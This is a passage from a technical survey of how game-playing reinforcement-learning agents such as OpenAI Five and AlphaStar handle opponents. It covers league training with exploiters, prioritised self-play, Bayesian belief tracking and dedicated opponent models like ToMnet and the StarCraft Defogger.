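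When the agent improved quickly, it soon stopped playing against its older versions. Later in training, as progress slowed, it played against a much wider range of them.

OpenAI also varied the games themselves. It drew the heroes on both teams at random and slightly changed their starting strength, gold and experience. In real matches, a script for OpenAI Five always bought the same set of items for a given hero. In training, the system swapped, added or removed some items so that the agent would also face enemies with other equipment. Berner and colleagues explain that an agent must meet a wide variety of situations in training to be robust to human strategies. Another of these measures, assigning heroes to particular lanes, made little difference.

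All this fits the robust-policy view, but Berner and colleagues do not endorse it, and they count modelling the opponent's behaviour among the requirements of strong play. The design implies only that OpenAI expected much of the agent's preparation for unfamiliar players to come from variety in training.

### How the league looks for weaknesses

DeepMind went further by including exploiters in its league, which had twelve learning agents, four for each race. In 44 days it created almost 900 players.

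| Agent | Number | Opponents | Return to the imitation-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | 35% current main agents; 50% all past players; 15% past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, or earlier versions of them while the exploiter is still losing heavily | Whenever it adds a copy to the league |
| League exploiter | 6 | All past players | 25% chance when it adds a copy to the league |

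A main exploiter adds a copy of itself to the pool of training opponents once it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after a time limit. Main agents then train against the copy and learn to defend against it. The exploiter can be a poor all-round player, since it is trained only to expose a weakness.

In game theory, the exploitability of a strategy is how much the best possible opponent can win against it, and an equilibrium strategy in a fair two-player zero-sum game has an exploitability of zero. Main exploiters are a practical, approximate test of exploitability. Vinyals and colleagues report that these exploiters became less successful during training, which suggests that the main agents were becoming harder to exploit.

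Plain fictitious play would choose evenly among past players, but the agent already beats many of these almost every time and learns little from them. DeepMind therefore used prioritised fictitious self-play. If x_B is the learning agent's probability of beating player B, the system chooses B with probability

f(x_B) / Σ f(x_C), summed over all candidate players C.

Main agents normally use f_hard(x) = (1 − x)^p, which favours the opponents they find hardest. A larger p gives these opponents a larger share of the games. An agent may learn little if it loses to nearly every opponent, so main exploiters and struggling main agents use f_var(x) = x(1 − x), which favours opponents of similar strength.

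Suppose an agent has three candidate opponents and beats them 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. With p = 2, f_hard gives them weights of 0.1² = 0.01, 0.5² = 0.25 and 0.8² = 0.64, so they get about 1%, 28% and 71% of the games. DI-engine's *starcraft player*, part of an open-source reimplementation of the league, also uses a squared weighting.

| Rule | Opponent beaten 90% of the time | Opponent beaten 50% of the time | Opponent beaten 20% of the time |
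|---|---|---|---|
| Even choice | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| f_hard with p = 2 | 1% | 28% | 71% |
| f_var | 18% | 50% | 32% |

The rule for choosing opponents determines which opponents the agent learns to beat. For example, the main agent might beat 99 of the 100 players in a league 95% of the time but always lose to the other, an exploiter. If each player is equally likely to be chosen, the exploiter appears in 1% of games, and an agent that ignores it still wins about 94% overall. Under f_hard with p = 2, the other 99 players have a combined weight of 99 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.25 and the exploiter has a weight of 1. The exploiter then appears in about 80% of games, so the agent cannot do well until it learns to beat it. Vinyals and colleagues describe f_hard as a smooth approximation to maximising the worst result instead of the average one. An equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game maximises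 the worst result exactly.

### What the league experiments found

DeepMind tested these choices in the simplified Protoss-only setting described earlier. It measured strength with Elo ratings, on a scale where a bot that never acts is rated 0 and the strongest standard computer opponent 603. It also compared leagues by "relative population performance", the expected result between two populations when each is represented by the mixture of its players that is hardest for the other to beat. A population that can't counter some of the other's strategies scores badly even if most of its players are strong.

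| League | Elo of main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Training with exploiters improved Elo and greatly improved relative population performance. Part of the Elo gain may have come from practice against similar opponents, because the agents DeepMind used to measure Elo included 20 early league exploiters from the full league.

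A second comparison used only main agents and changed only the method for choosing their opponents. To measure forgetting, DeepMind took each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions and averaged it over training.

| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Latest agents only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Even choice of past players | 1,143 | 69% |
| Prioritised choice of past players | 1,273 | 70% |
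| Half latest agents, half prioritised choice | 1,540 | 71% |

Training only against the latest agents gave almost the best Elo rating, but typically left some past version that beat the agent more often than not. Adding prioritised past players improved the rating by just 21 points but raised the lowest win rate against past versions from 46% to 71%. If DeepMind had measured only average strength, it would have missed most of this benefit. Agents trained only against past players could still beat old versions but learned slowly. Combining the latest agents with past players gave the best results of the four methods on both measures.

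The full league shows a similar pattern. Vinyals and colleagues counted cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each at least 70% of the time. In the whole league, they found around 3,000,000 cycles that involved at least one exploiter and around 200 that involved only main agents. Newer main agents also beat older ones consistently, so training against specialised exploiters seems to have produced main agents that rarely formed cycles among themselves.

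DeepMind also tested the main agents on strategies from outside the league. It trained 17 validation agents without exploiters, each following a strategy chosen by hand, such as early flying units or a "cannon rush", in which a player builds defensive turrets next to the opponent's base. Vinyals and colleagues report that the main agents did better and better against them over the course of training. (The caption of the corresponding graph describes the rising line as the proportion of validation agents that *beat* the main agents, which would mean the opposite and is presumably a slip.)

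This is good evidence that robustness carried over to opponents the agents had not trained against. But the validation agents used the same kind of network, learned in a similar way, and drew their strategies from the same body of human play. An opponent with quite different habits would be a harder test. The experiment also does not show how the main agents coped. They might have used the same sound plan against all 17, or recognised a cannon rush early and switched to the right defence.

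Hernandez (2022), in *Opponent Awareness at all levels of the Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Stack*, likewise found that the sequence of opponents an agent faces greatly affects how it learns in two-player zero-sum games. He also found that agents needed less experience to learn good responses to the opponents they met in training when he added opponent models to an existing learning method. This result fits the robust-policy view less well, because a model of the opponent may help an agent find a strategy even if the finished strategy can do without one.

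### Where the argument falls short

None of these training methods guarantees an equilibrium. Fictitious play requires each new policy to be a best response to the earlier ones, but a large neural network improves by small steps and may not find the best response. An exploiter has the same limitation, so it can miss a weakness that exists. Prioritised sampling also departs from the even mixture of earlier policies that the convergence proof requires. Brown and Sandholm suggest the lack of a guarantee as a possible reason why people learned to beat the Dota 2 and StarCraft II systems with experience. They support robust play without adaptation for poker, but they don't claim that OpenAI Five or AlphaStar achieved it.

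Dota 2 raises a further difficulty because each side has five heroes. Brown and Sandholm treat a team as a single player because teammates share a goal and can communicate freely. OpenAI Five doesn't quite meet this condition, since each hero has its own copy of the network, with its own hidden state, and chooses its actions separately. Suppose two heroes must attack the same one of two towers to destroy it, and the enemy can defend only one. If the heroes share a coin toss, they always choose the same tower and succeed half the time. If each hero tosses its own coin, they choose the same tower only half the time, so their chance of success falls to 1/4, which is the most that separate choices can guarantee.

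In practice the loss is probably much smaller. The five copies share their vision and receive part of one another's processed inputs, which can include what each hero has just done, so if one hero starts walking towards a tower, the others can follow. Still, the guarantee for two players does not directly apply to such a team.

A strategy that is safe against every enemy is also not necessarily compatible with every teammate. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which several players each choose a point on a ring and try to stay as far from the others as possible. Every evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many equilibria. If each player works out a different one, their points will probably not be evenly spaced, even though every player has followed an equilibrium strategy. A hero that has trained only with copies of itself could have the same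 trouble with an unfamiliar teammate.

Hidden information also weakens the view, because an equilibrium strategy still has to respond to evidence. In the earlier example, after a ward at the river showed nothing, a Blue player put the chance that a Red hero was waiting in the trees at 25%, up from 20%. An equilibrium player would need to use the same evidence, but its starting percentages would come from how an equilibrium opponent divides its time between the base, the river and the trees, rather than from this Red player's habits.

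Pluribus has to account for what its opponents might hold and for what they can infer about its own hand. If it bet only when it held the best possible hand, its opponents would learn to fold whenever it bet. It therefore tracks how likely it would be to reach the current situation with each hand it could hold, and calculates what it would do with every one of them before playing its actual hand. An observer who knew its strategy would assign the same probabilities to its cards. This comes close to level 4, although Brown and Sandholm built the calculation in and it concerns any such observer, not the beliefs of a particular person at the table. When Pluribus looks ahead, it also considers that each of the other players might continue with the blueprint or switch to a version that folds, calls or raises more often.

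In principle, a program could skip such calculations during play if it had a table of the right action probabilities for every possible game history, but Dota 2 and StarCraft II have far too many histories for that. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar also do not search ahead during a match, so their networks have to do this work, whether through explicit estimates or rougher heuristics.

The robust-policy view is therefore most plausible as the claim that an agent can play very well without learning what distinguishes its current opponent from others. It is much less plausible that an agent could play well with no expectations about opponents at all. League training gives some reason to doubt even the narrower claim. A main agent faces hundreds of saved players with different strategies, and the best policy against them may involve working out during the game which kind of player it is facing, as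 supporters of the implicit-model view would expect.

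## The view that a model of others forms in the network's memory

Supporters of the implicit-model view reason that an agent under fog of war has to act before it can see everything that matters. Its best action depends on which of several hidden situations is real, and the probability of each depends on what opponents usually do. Training that rewards winning should therefore favour a memory that holds information about opponents. Berner and colleagues may have had this argument in mind when they wrote that strong Dota 2 play requires modelling the opponent, although they do not spell it out.

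### Weighing hidden possibilities

A StarCraft II example with invented numbers shows how the argument works. Opponents open with air units in 20% of games and with ground units in the other 80%. A scout may see a certain building going up early, which happens in 90% of air games and 30% of ground games. Bayes' rule gives the probability of air units once the scout has seen this sign:

P(air | sign) = P(sign | air) · P(air) / [P(sign | air) · P(air) + P(sign | ground) · P(ground)]

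= 0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43.

Air units are still less likely than ground units, but the best reply may have changed. If the scout finds no sign, the probability of air units falls to 0.02 / 0.58, or about 3%. The table gives the agent's chance of winning with each of two replies.

| Reply | Against air | Against ground | Before scouting | After the sign | After no sign |
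|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-air defences | 70% | 50% | 54% | 59% | 51% |
| Ground army | 30% | 70% | 62% | 53% | 69% |

Anti-air defences are the better response when the probability of air units exceeds one third. An agent that always builds a ground army wins 62% of its games, while one that scouts and responds to what it finds wins 64.4%, ignoring the resources spent on scouting.

The 20%, 90% and 30% describe how opponents behave in general. If opponents opened with air units half the time, the same sign would raise the probability to 75%. A network that uses the sign well has to learn such general facts during training and store them in its weights. Its hidden state would then hold the 43% estimate for the opponent in the current game.

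Each scouting trip changes the odds of air units, which start at 1 to 4. A trip that finds the sign multiplies them by 0.9/0.3 = 3, and one that misses it multiplies them by 0.1/0.7 = 1/7, assuming that the trips are independent once the opponent has chosen a plan. Two sightings give odds of 9 to 4, or 69%. One sighting and one miss give 3 to 28, or about 10%, and the ground army is the better reply again. Because the order of the results doesn't matter, the agent doesn't need to remember which of 1,024 possible sequences occurred over ten trips. It needs only the number of sightings, which has eleven possible values. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic, because it keeps everything in the past that helps to predict the future.

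If the hidden situation can change, the calculation has another step. With b(s) for the current probability of situation s, and o for the next observation,

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) · Σ P(s′ | s) · b(s), summed over the earlier situations s.

P(s′ | s) is the probability that situation s leads to situation s′. In these games, that probability depends largely on what the opponent does, so levels 1 and 2 overlap.

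### How training can lead to such estimates

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains how a network could learn to behave as if it were applying Bayes' rule without anyone programming the rule into it. Nobody programmed it into OpenAI Five or AlphaStar. The paper covers memory-based meta-learning, in which a network with a memory (its hidden state) trains on many tasks. For each episode, the training system picks a task at random and resets the memory, but does not reveal which task it picked. The weights stay fixed within an episode, so the network can adapt to the task only through its hidden state.

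In the example, 1,000 training games would include 200 against air units and 800 against ground units. The sign appears in 180 of the air games and 240 of the ground games, so 43% of the 420 games with the sign are air games. On average, anti-air defences would win 246 of those 420 games and a ground army would win 222, so reinforcement learning favours anti-air defences after the sign. The network never has to calculate a probability, because the games with the sign already include air and ground games in the right proportions.

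For prediction tasks, Ortega and colleagues show that a network that minimises its average error over such episodes will approximate

P(xₜ | history) = Σ P(θ | history) · P(xₜ | θ, history), summed over the possible tasks θ,

where xₜ is the next observation. If each θ is a kind of opponent, this is a level 2 prediction that improves as the network finds out which kind it is facing. The formula resembles the earlier one for goals, but θ can stand for any difference between opponents. They extend the argument to agents that learn from reward, which are harder to train because the best policy is not known in advance.

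Ortega and colleagues illustrate the theory with a coin of unknown bias. An ideal predictor needs to store only the numbers of heads and tails so far, and it gives heads a probability of (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2), which is 3/5 after two heads and a tail. They trained an LSTM of 20 units on this task. When they plotted its memory states, the plot closely resembled the grid of possible counts.

The theory assumes that the network's memory is large enough, that training finds the best solution, and that the tasks the network later faces are among those it trained on.

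### Tests where the right answer is known

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) tested the theory on 14 small tasks for which the ideal behaviour can be calculated. They trained LSTMs on ten prediction tasks and four "bandit" tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown payouts. They trained the bandit agents on reward alone. In both kinds of task, the trained networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal agents.

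The trained agent's memory states only partly matched those of the ideal agent. Mikulik and colleagues trained small networks to translate the memory states of one agent into those of the other, and checked whether the translated states still produced the right outputs. Translation from the trained agent to the ideal agent worked well, but translation in the other direction did not always work. They suspect that the trained agent unnecessarily distinguished between sequences that an ideal agent treats as the same, such as heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads.

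Even some untrained networks had memory states that translated well into the ideal agent's. Mikulik and colleagues suggest that a large random network ends up in a different memory state for almost every history, so a sufficiently powerful translator can compute the belief from that state. A probe could likewise recover an estimate that the network never learned to make.

A network seems to remember information mainly when it affects reward. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained recurrent networks to estimate the value of actions in several tasks. In one, an agent sees at the start of a long corridor which way it must turn at the end. As the networks improved, their hidden states contained more information about the correct belief. When Lambrechts and colleagues added variables that changed at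 random and had no effect on reward, the networks gradually lost information about them. This suggests that a game-playing agent would remember facts about an opponent that help it win and forget others. In several of the tasks, LSTMs, which OpenAI and DeepMind both used, earned less reward than some other recurrent networks and held less information about the belief.

A more recent experiment gives more reason to doubt training on reward alone. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, compared agents trained only on reward with similar agents whose memory learned to predict the next observation and reward. On easier tasks both kinds of agent played almost perfectly, but the predictive agents' memory was closer to the ideal belief.

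On some harder tasks, only the predictive agents played well. In one, an agent chooses among eleven levers. One of the first ten gives a reward of 5 and the other nine give 1. The eleventh gives at most 1, but the exact amount reveals which lever gives 5. The reward-only agents learned to pull the eleventh lever first but failed to use the information consistently. The task has no opponent, but it resembles scouting in StarCraft II, where a player also gives something up to find out where a larger reward is.

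### Whether training opponents varied enough

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, studied how the variety of opponents affects learning. They used the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns a higher reward in any single round, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each agent played half of its 100-round games against another learning agent and half against a simple program. The program was defined by five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents received no label identifying the opponent.

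Agents that trained only against the simple programs learned to identify a program's strategy and find the best reply within a single game. They also trained to predict how the game would continue, so this result does not show that reward alone would be enough. In the full mixture, agents learned to cooperate with each other, including agents that trained only on reward. When Weis and colleagues removed the simple programs, or told the agents who their opponent was, the agents learned to defect instead. They conclude that agents learn to infer an opponent's strategy when training requires it. The evidence from these last two comparisons is indirect because it shows how often the agents cooperated, not what they had inferred.

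OpenAI Five's self-play only partly meets the condition. The heroes and their starting strength varied, and the policy sampled its actions from a probability distribution, so even a copy of the agent could be in many places. The agent therefore had plenty of practice at estimating hidden positions and predicting what a copy of itself would do. It had much less practice at telling different kinds of player apart, because its opponent in most games was its own latest version. A style that appears in 1% of games starts with odds of 1 to 99. Evidence would have to favour that style by about 50 to 1 before its probability passed one third, the point at which the agent in the air-unit example should change its reply.

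Self-play can also make the opponents more alike. At one stage, Berner and colleagues noticed that their agents preferred to keep all five heroes in a single lane. If opponents always do this, an agent has little to infer about how they have divided their heroes between lanes. Hoping to encourage different styles, OpenAI also briefly randomised a setting called team spirit, which controls how far each hero's reward depends on the whole team's results instead of its own. It chose one of four values for each game, but soon decided that this was not helping. The network received the value as an input, so it would not have needed to infer it from anyone's behaviour.

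DeepMind's league was more varied, and its agents had to scout to find out what the opponent was building. But the league matched agents more often with opponents they struggled to beat, which would affect the probabilities they learned. If air openings made up half of AlphaStar's training games, it would infer a 75% chance of air units from the sign in the example, even on Battle.net, where the correct figure might be 43%.

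Exploiters could also make a sign less useful. If ground players in the league learned to fake it in 80% of their games, the probability of air units after the sign would be only 0.18/0.82, or 22%, and an agent would do best to ignore it. Weis and colleagues found a related problem in their much simpler game. When they froze an agent that adapted to its opponents and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to exploit this adaptation and took a larger share of the reward. An agent that does not respond to a sign may therefore have learned that opponents use it to mislead.

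Human players are a further difficulty, especially for OpenAI Five, which never encountered them in training. A strict Bayesian that assigns zero probability to a kind of opponent will keep it at zero whatever it observes. A neural network is less rigid, but the theory does not guarantee how it will treat a player unlike any in its training.

### Whether a rule for replying is a model

An agent in the air-unit example can get the full benefit of scouting from a simple rule to build anti-air defences if the sign appears. The rule contains no probability and no representation of air units. It fits the statistics of opponents' behaviour, but whether it counts as a model of the opponents is disputed.

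With a single sign, a rule and an estimate produce the same play. They are easier to tell apart when several signs bear on several decisions. If five different signs point to air units and four decisions depend on them, separate rules need 20 connections from signs to decisions. A shared estimate needs only nine, five in and four out, but a network with 159 million parameters may be large enough that the saving doesn't matter.

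A network with a shared estimate of how likely air units are should treat two signs that make them equally likely as interchangeable in every decision that depends on air units. It should also correctly handle combinations of signs it has rarely seen, such as when later evidence cancels out an earlier sighting. A network with separate rules could handle each familiar sign correctly and still fail on a new combination. Intervening on the shared estimate should change all the related decisions together.

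Some researchers attach little importance to the distinction. Ortega and colleagues write that agents with a good memory "behave as if they had a probabilistic model". On their account, near-optimal behaviour needs only a memory that keeps the right statistics, though they do not argue that it is meaningless to ask for more. Goodman and Lucas include an "environmental" category in their list of opponent models, for reinforcement learning in which an agent treats other players as part of its environment and its policy comes to reflect their behaviour. They say that this is not quite the same as having no opponent model. By that standard, both OpenAI Five and AlphaStar have a model of their opponents because of how they learned. Albrecht and Stone's definition is stricter. It requires a prediction about the other agent, so a reply rule does not qualify, because it produces only the agent's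 own action.

Kuo and colleagues have some evidence that the two kinds of agent behave differently in new situations, which would give the distinction practical consequences. In one task, an agent listens to unreliable sounds to work out which of two doors hides a tiger that can move between them. Agents trained with sounds that were right 70% of the time then faced a version with 80% accuracy. The predictive agents averaged a score of about −16 and the reward-only agents about −26. The reward-only agents had also done worse on the version they trained on, so the gap may not be due entirely to the change in accuracy. Still, the result suggests that how an agent represents its situation can matter when conditions change, as they do when an agent trained against copies of itself plays a person.

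### From behaviour to goals and beliefs

The Bayesian argument covers all four levels in principle, but it supports levels 1 and 2 more firmly than levels 3 and 4. When an agent plays a copy of itself, what happens next depends partly on the copy's hidden state, which the agent can't observe. A perfect Bayesian would assign probabilities to everything in that state, including the copy's plans and its estimates of the agent's own position. But five enemy copies of OpenAI Five have 20,480 numbers in their hidden states, and the agent has only 4,096 in its own. It could not store probabilities for all the possible values, so it would have to keep a much smaller summary, and training would favour whatever information affects its own reward.

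This compression may discard information about other players' goals. In the earlier Dota 2 example, the Blue hero should retreat for now whether the Red hero is after a kill or the tower. The network can treat the two goals alike until they call for different actions, and by then the Red hero's movements may have revealed its goal. Distinguishing the goals earlier helps only if some of the evidence, such as the route the Red hero took before it went out of sight, will no longer be available when the actions differ.

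An agent that does make the distinction may still store only a forecast of whether the Red hero will chase or stay, which is level 2. The simple programs in the prisoner's dilemma experiment had no goals or beliefs, and agents still learned to adapt to them within a game. Similarly, an agent could learn that heroes who have not passed near a ward tend to stay hidden, and use this to set a trap, without representing what those heroes believe. Representing the belief itself would be more useful if the same false belief led opponents to act differently in too many situations for the agent to learn a separate habit for each.

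## The view that agents need an explicit model of other players

An agent that trains mostly against itself can become very good at predicting its own play, but supporters of the explicit-model view doubt that this ability extends to other players.

Ruhdorfer's master's thesis, *Into the Minds of the Chefs* (2023), describes an example of this problem in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and serve soup together. In one kitchen, the cook on the right is close to the onions and the cook on the left is close to the serving counter. Self-play agents divide the work accordingly, so the agent on the right puts onions into pots and never serves. Two copies score well together, but if the partner on the left does not serve, the pair scores zero. The agent on the right never had to find out whether its partner would serve, because in training its partner always did.

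More self-play would not help, since a copy of the agent would keep serving. Training with varied partners might help, so supporters of the explicit-model view also have to explain why variety alone is not enough. Their best answer is that reward contains very little information about what other players are doing. Suppose an opponent in StarCraft II secretly builds an aircraft factory in the fourth minute and wins in the ninth. The agent receives a single −1 for the game, and training has to spread that penalty across thousands of actions. If the network also had to predict at every step which buildings the opponent owns, missing the factory would be a specific error from the fourth minute onwards, which training could correct.

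Developers can also train a predictor on games that the agent never played, including recorded games between people. DeepMind had such recordings for AlphaStar but used them to teach it to imitate the players, not to predict their opponents. Kuo and colleagues' results on the eleven-lever task suggest that learning to predict helps, although that task had no opponent.

### A network designed to model others

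In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) built the ToMnet, a network whose only purpose is to model other agents. It predicts what agents will do as they move around an 11-by-11 grid with walls and coloured objects, and does not act in the grid itself. For each agent, it receives recordings of some past episodes and of the current episode so far, but no information about the agent's rewards, policy or identity.

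The ToMnet has three parts. A "character net" f turns each past episode τⱼ into a vector of numbers and adds the vectors up. A "mental state net" g processes the current episode. A "prediction net" h combines both results with the current state of the grid x:

c = Σ f(τⱼ), summed over the past episodes j

m = g(current episode so far, c)

prediction = h(x, c, m)

The vector c describes what the agent is generally like, and m describes its situation in the current episode. The network predicts the agent's next action, the object it will eventually take and the squares it is likely to visit. Rabinowitz and colleagues compare this to Bayesian inference. The network's weights act as the prior and encode what it has learned about agents in general, while c encodes what it has learned about one particular agent.

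In one experiment, each agent preferred one of four objects, but 20% of the agents were penalized so heavily for moving that they usually took the closest object. After the ToMnet observed an agent make a long detour for an orange object, it predicted that the agent would seek orange again from anywhere in a new grid. If the agent had taken the nearest object, the ToMnet's predictions about its preference were less certain, because an agent with a heavy movement penalty would have done the same. This is a level 3 inference because it separates an agent's preference for an object from how far the agent will move to get it.

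The false-belief test was harder. It follows the Sally-Anne test from psychology, in which someone leaves an object in one place and another person moves it unseen. An observer who understands false beliefs expects the owner to look in the old place. In the grid, agents had to reach a star before collecting their preferred object, and they could see only the 5-by-5 block of squares around them. When an agent stepped on the star, the other objects had a 10% chance of swapping places. Rabinowitz and colleagues steered agents past their preferred object to stars at various distances. Agents became much less likely to turn back towards the object's old location if it moved within view, but a move out of view did not affect their next step.

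The ToMnet received the whole grid as input, including every swap, but predicting the agents correctly required more than the object's actual location. Its predictions matched the agents' behaviour, even for agents it had not trained on, except that it predicted some reaction to distant swaps the agents could not see. Rabinowitz and colleagues were most surprised that it did about as well when trained without any swaps.

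The ToMnet may have made this prediction without representing what the agent believes, although the result looks like level 4. The network also received the earlier frames of the episode, which showed the object in its old place. Training included no swaps, so old and current positions always agreed, and the network could have learned to read the position of distant objects from the earlier frames. It would then predict that the agent returns to the old place.

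A 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* raises a related doubt about ToMnet-N, a later version of ToMnet. Around 10% of ToMnet-N's training data consisted of false-belief scenarios, and the paper attributes the model's success mainly to patterns in that data. This criticism doesn't fully apply to the original ToMnet because of the result without swaps.

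In another experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the agents to report where they thought each object was, and trained the ToMnet to predict these reports. The ToMnet learned that agents with a narrower view were more likely to report false beliefs. But this method needs access to the beliefs of the agents it learns from, which developers of a game-playing system would not have for human opponents.

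The ToMnet also depends on the population it trains on. In a simple experiment with agents that moved at random, it predicted new agents better when they were of the kind it had trained on. A dedicated model can therefore have the same trouble with unfamiliar players as a self-play agent. In Dota 2 or StarCraft II, the observer would also need to work with a restricted view of its own and be part of an agent that acts. Rabinowitz and colleagues list both as further steps that they had not taken.

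### Predicting a player and adapting to one

An agent that contains a good predictor may still fail to use it. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish between "literal" theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, and "functional" theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them. They measure the literal kind by how far an agent's predictions are from the other player's actual behaviour. For the functional kind, they use regret, the reward an agent misses by not playing the best response:

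regret = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ), summed over the rounds t,

where rₜ is the reward the agent received in round t and r*ₜ is the reward from the best response to this particular player.

The equilibrium player in the earlier rock-paper-scissors example has a regret of 1 per round against someone who always throws rock. If it also predicted rock every time, its literal theory of mind would be perfect, but its regret would still be 1 per round.

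Riemer and colleagues found almost exactly this in Llama 2, an older language model. The 70-billion-parameter version predicted 96.8% of the moves of opponents who always made the same throw, but had a regret of 0.97 per round. If it had played the best reply to its own predictions, its regret would have been about 0.05. By contrast, a small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 had a regret of 0.07, although it predicted only 64% of the moves correctly.

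A successful probe of OpenAI Five or AlphaStar would be evidence of literal theory of mind, and evidence of functional theory of mind would come from seeing the agent adapt its play suitably to its opponent. Both terms are broader than theory of mind as defined earlier, because they include predicting that someone will throw rock again, which is only level 2.

Riemer and colleagues argue that an agent does not necessarily need an explicit model to adapt, since reinforcement learning can in principle represent the same behaviour with or without one. If they are right, the explicit-model view has to be that adaptive play is hard to learn without a dedicated model, not impossible, because ordinary training is unlikely to find it or takes much longer to do so.

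### Giving a StarCraft bot a better view through the fog

*Forward Modeling for Partial Observation Strategy Games* presents a dedicated model, the StarCraft Defogger, and tests both its predictions and their effect on play. The model is for StarCraft: Brood War, an earlier game than the one AlphaStar plays. It was trained on recordings of about 65,000 games between people, which reveal what each player was hiding. The Defogger divides the map into squares and predicts how many units of each type are in each square, at present or up to 30 seconds later. It includes an LSTM so that sightings from minutes ago can influence the prediction.

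They scored the predictions with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if a model misses units or predicts units that aren't there. In predicting where hidden units currently were on the finer of two grids, the best simple rule scored 0.27 and the best network 0.45. That rule places a unit where the player last saw it, much as OpenAI Five's input does for enemy heroes. For predictions 30 seconds ahead, the scores were 0.26 and 0.44. Simple rules already scored 0.88 or 0.89 at predicting which types of building the opponent had, which left less room for improvement. The networks scored between 0.89 and 0.95.

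The Defogger then supplied information to a strong StarCraft bot with hand-written rules. The bot used it for tactics (where to send its army and when to fight), for building (what to construct and which units to produce), or for both. The bot played 1,820 games in each condition against bots by other developers, and won 61% without the Defogger. The table gives its win rate with different kinds of information.

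| Information about enemy units | Tactics only | Building only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| True current positions | 57% | 66% | 72% |
| Defogger's estimate of the present | 57% | 62% | 59% |
| Defogger's forecast, 5 seconds ahead | 61% | 66% | 61% |
| Defogger's forecast, 30 seconds ahead | 50% | 59% | 49% |

In the best case, the Defogger helped the bot's building decisions as much as knowing the true positions did. The win rate rose from 61% to 66%. Each rate has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so the rise is probably not due to chance, even though it is the best of nine results. The Defogger was trained only on games between people, but the opponents were programs, which is some evidence that a dedicated model can work against players unlike those it learned from.

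But the same predictions often made the bot play worse. Even the enemy's true positions lowered its win rate when it used them only for tactics. The developers had tuned the bot's rules for last-seen positions and did not retune them. They suggest that errors that varied from moment to moment were especially harmful in battle. When the Defogger underestimated the enemy, the bot attacked, and when the estimate then rose, it retreated, losing units each time. Such errors do less harm to decisions about what to build because they tend to average out. The bot therefore had better literal theory of mind in the broad sense, but this improved only some of its decisions.

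### When a wrong model is worse than none

The Defogger's predictions were better than the information they replaced. Goodman and Lucas used the war game mentioned earlier to test what happens when a model is inaccurate. In the game, two sides move forces between points on a map. There is no fog of war, so players have to predict moves but not hidden positions. Two planning programs each simulated 50 possible continuations before every decision. The programs modeled the opponent using small rule-based players that differed mainly in the odds they required before attacking.

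The first program, an evolutionary planner, makes random changes to a plan of up to four actions and keeps the changes that help. A model of an opponent that attacks only at odds of 10 to 1 improved the planner's results only if the real opponent required odds of at least 9 to 1. Against most bolder opponents, the planner did better when it assumed that the enemy would do nothing. In a tournament against a range of opponents, it won 57.0% of its games without a model and between 51.1% and 53.9% with various models.

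The other program, a tree-search planner, builds a branching tree of possible moves. It coped better with inaccurate models and had its best overall result when it modelled the opponent as another tree-search planner. This seems to favour the approach closest to self-play. But seven of the 13 players in that tournament were tree-search planners themselves. Separating the results by type of opponent gives a different picture:

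| How the tree-search planner models its opponent | Wins against six rule-based players | Wins against seven tree-search planners | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 54.7% | 52.3% | 53.4% |
| As another tree-search planner | 53.0% | 55.9% | 54.5% |
| As one of four rule-based players | 56.4–56.9% | 46.7–47.6% | 51.3–51.9% |

The first two columns of results have standard errors of a little under one percentage point. The planner that modelled others as itself therefore did clearly better than the one without a model against similar planners, but no better, and perhaps slightly worse, against rule-based players. On the explicit-model view, self-play agents should show a similar pattern, because they have learned to expect copies of themselves. Planners with rule-based models, however, did badly against tree-search planners. An agent that expects strangers would need to work out which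 model fits its current opponent, and Goodman and Lucas did not test models that adapt during a game.

It is unclear why inaccurate models hurt the evolutionary planner so much more. The reason may be that a long plan relies on a series of expected enemy moves. Shortening its plans to a single action reduced the harm from a wrong model but did not eliminate it. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar do not plan ahead in this way, so the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to them.

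### An opponent model inside league training

Huang, Wu and colleagues, in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023), came much closer to AlphaStar. They reimplemented its league on a smaller scale and added both a dedicated opponent model and exploiters that each pursue a chosen strategy. The result, ROA-Star, plays only Protoss against Protoss, on a single map.

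The opponent model has an encoder and a decoder. At each moment, the encoder receives everything the agent has seen of the opponent so far and compresses it into a short vector h. From h, the decoder predicts what the agent cannot see: how many of each unit and building the opponent has, which technologies it is researching, and whether it has put important buildings outside its base. Huang and colleagues trained both parts on 120,938 recorded games between people. In simplified form, training minimises

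−log p(y | h) + β · KL(q(h), N(0, 1)),

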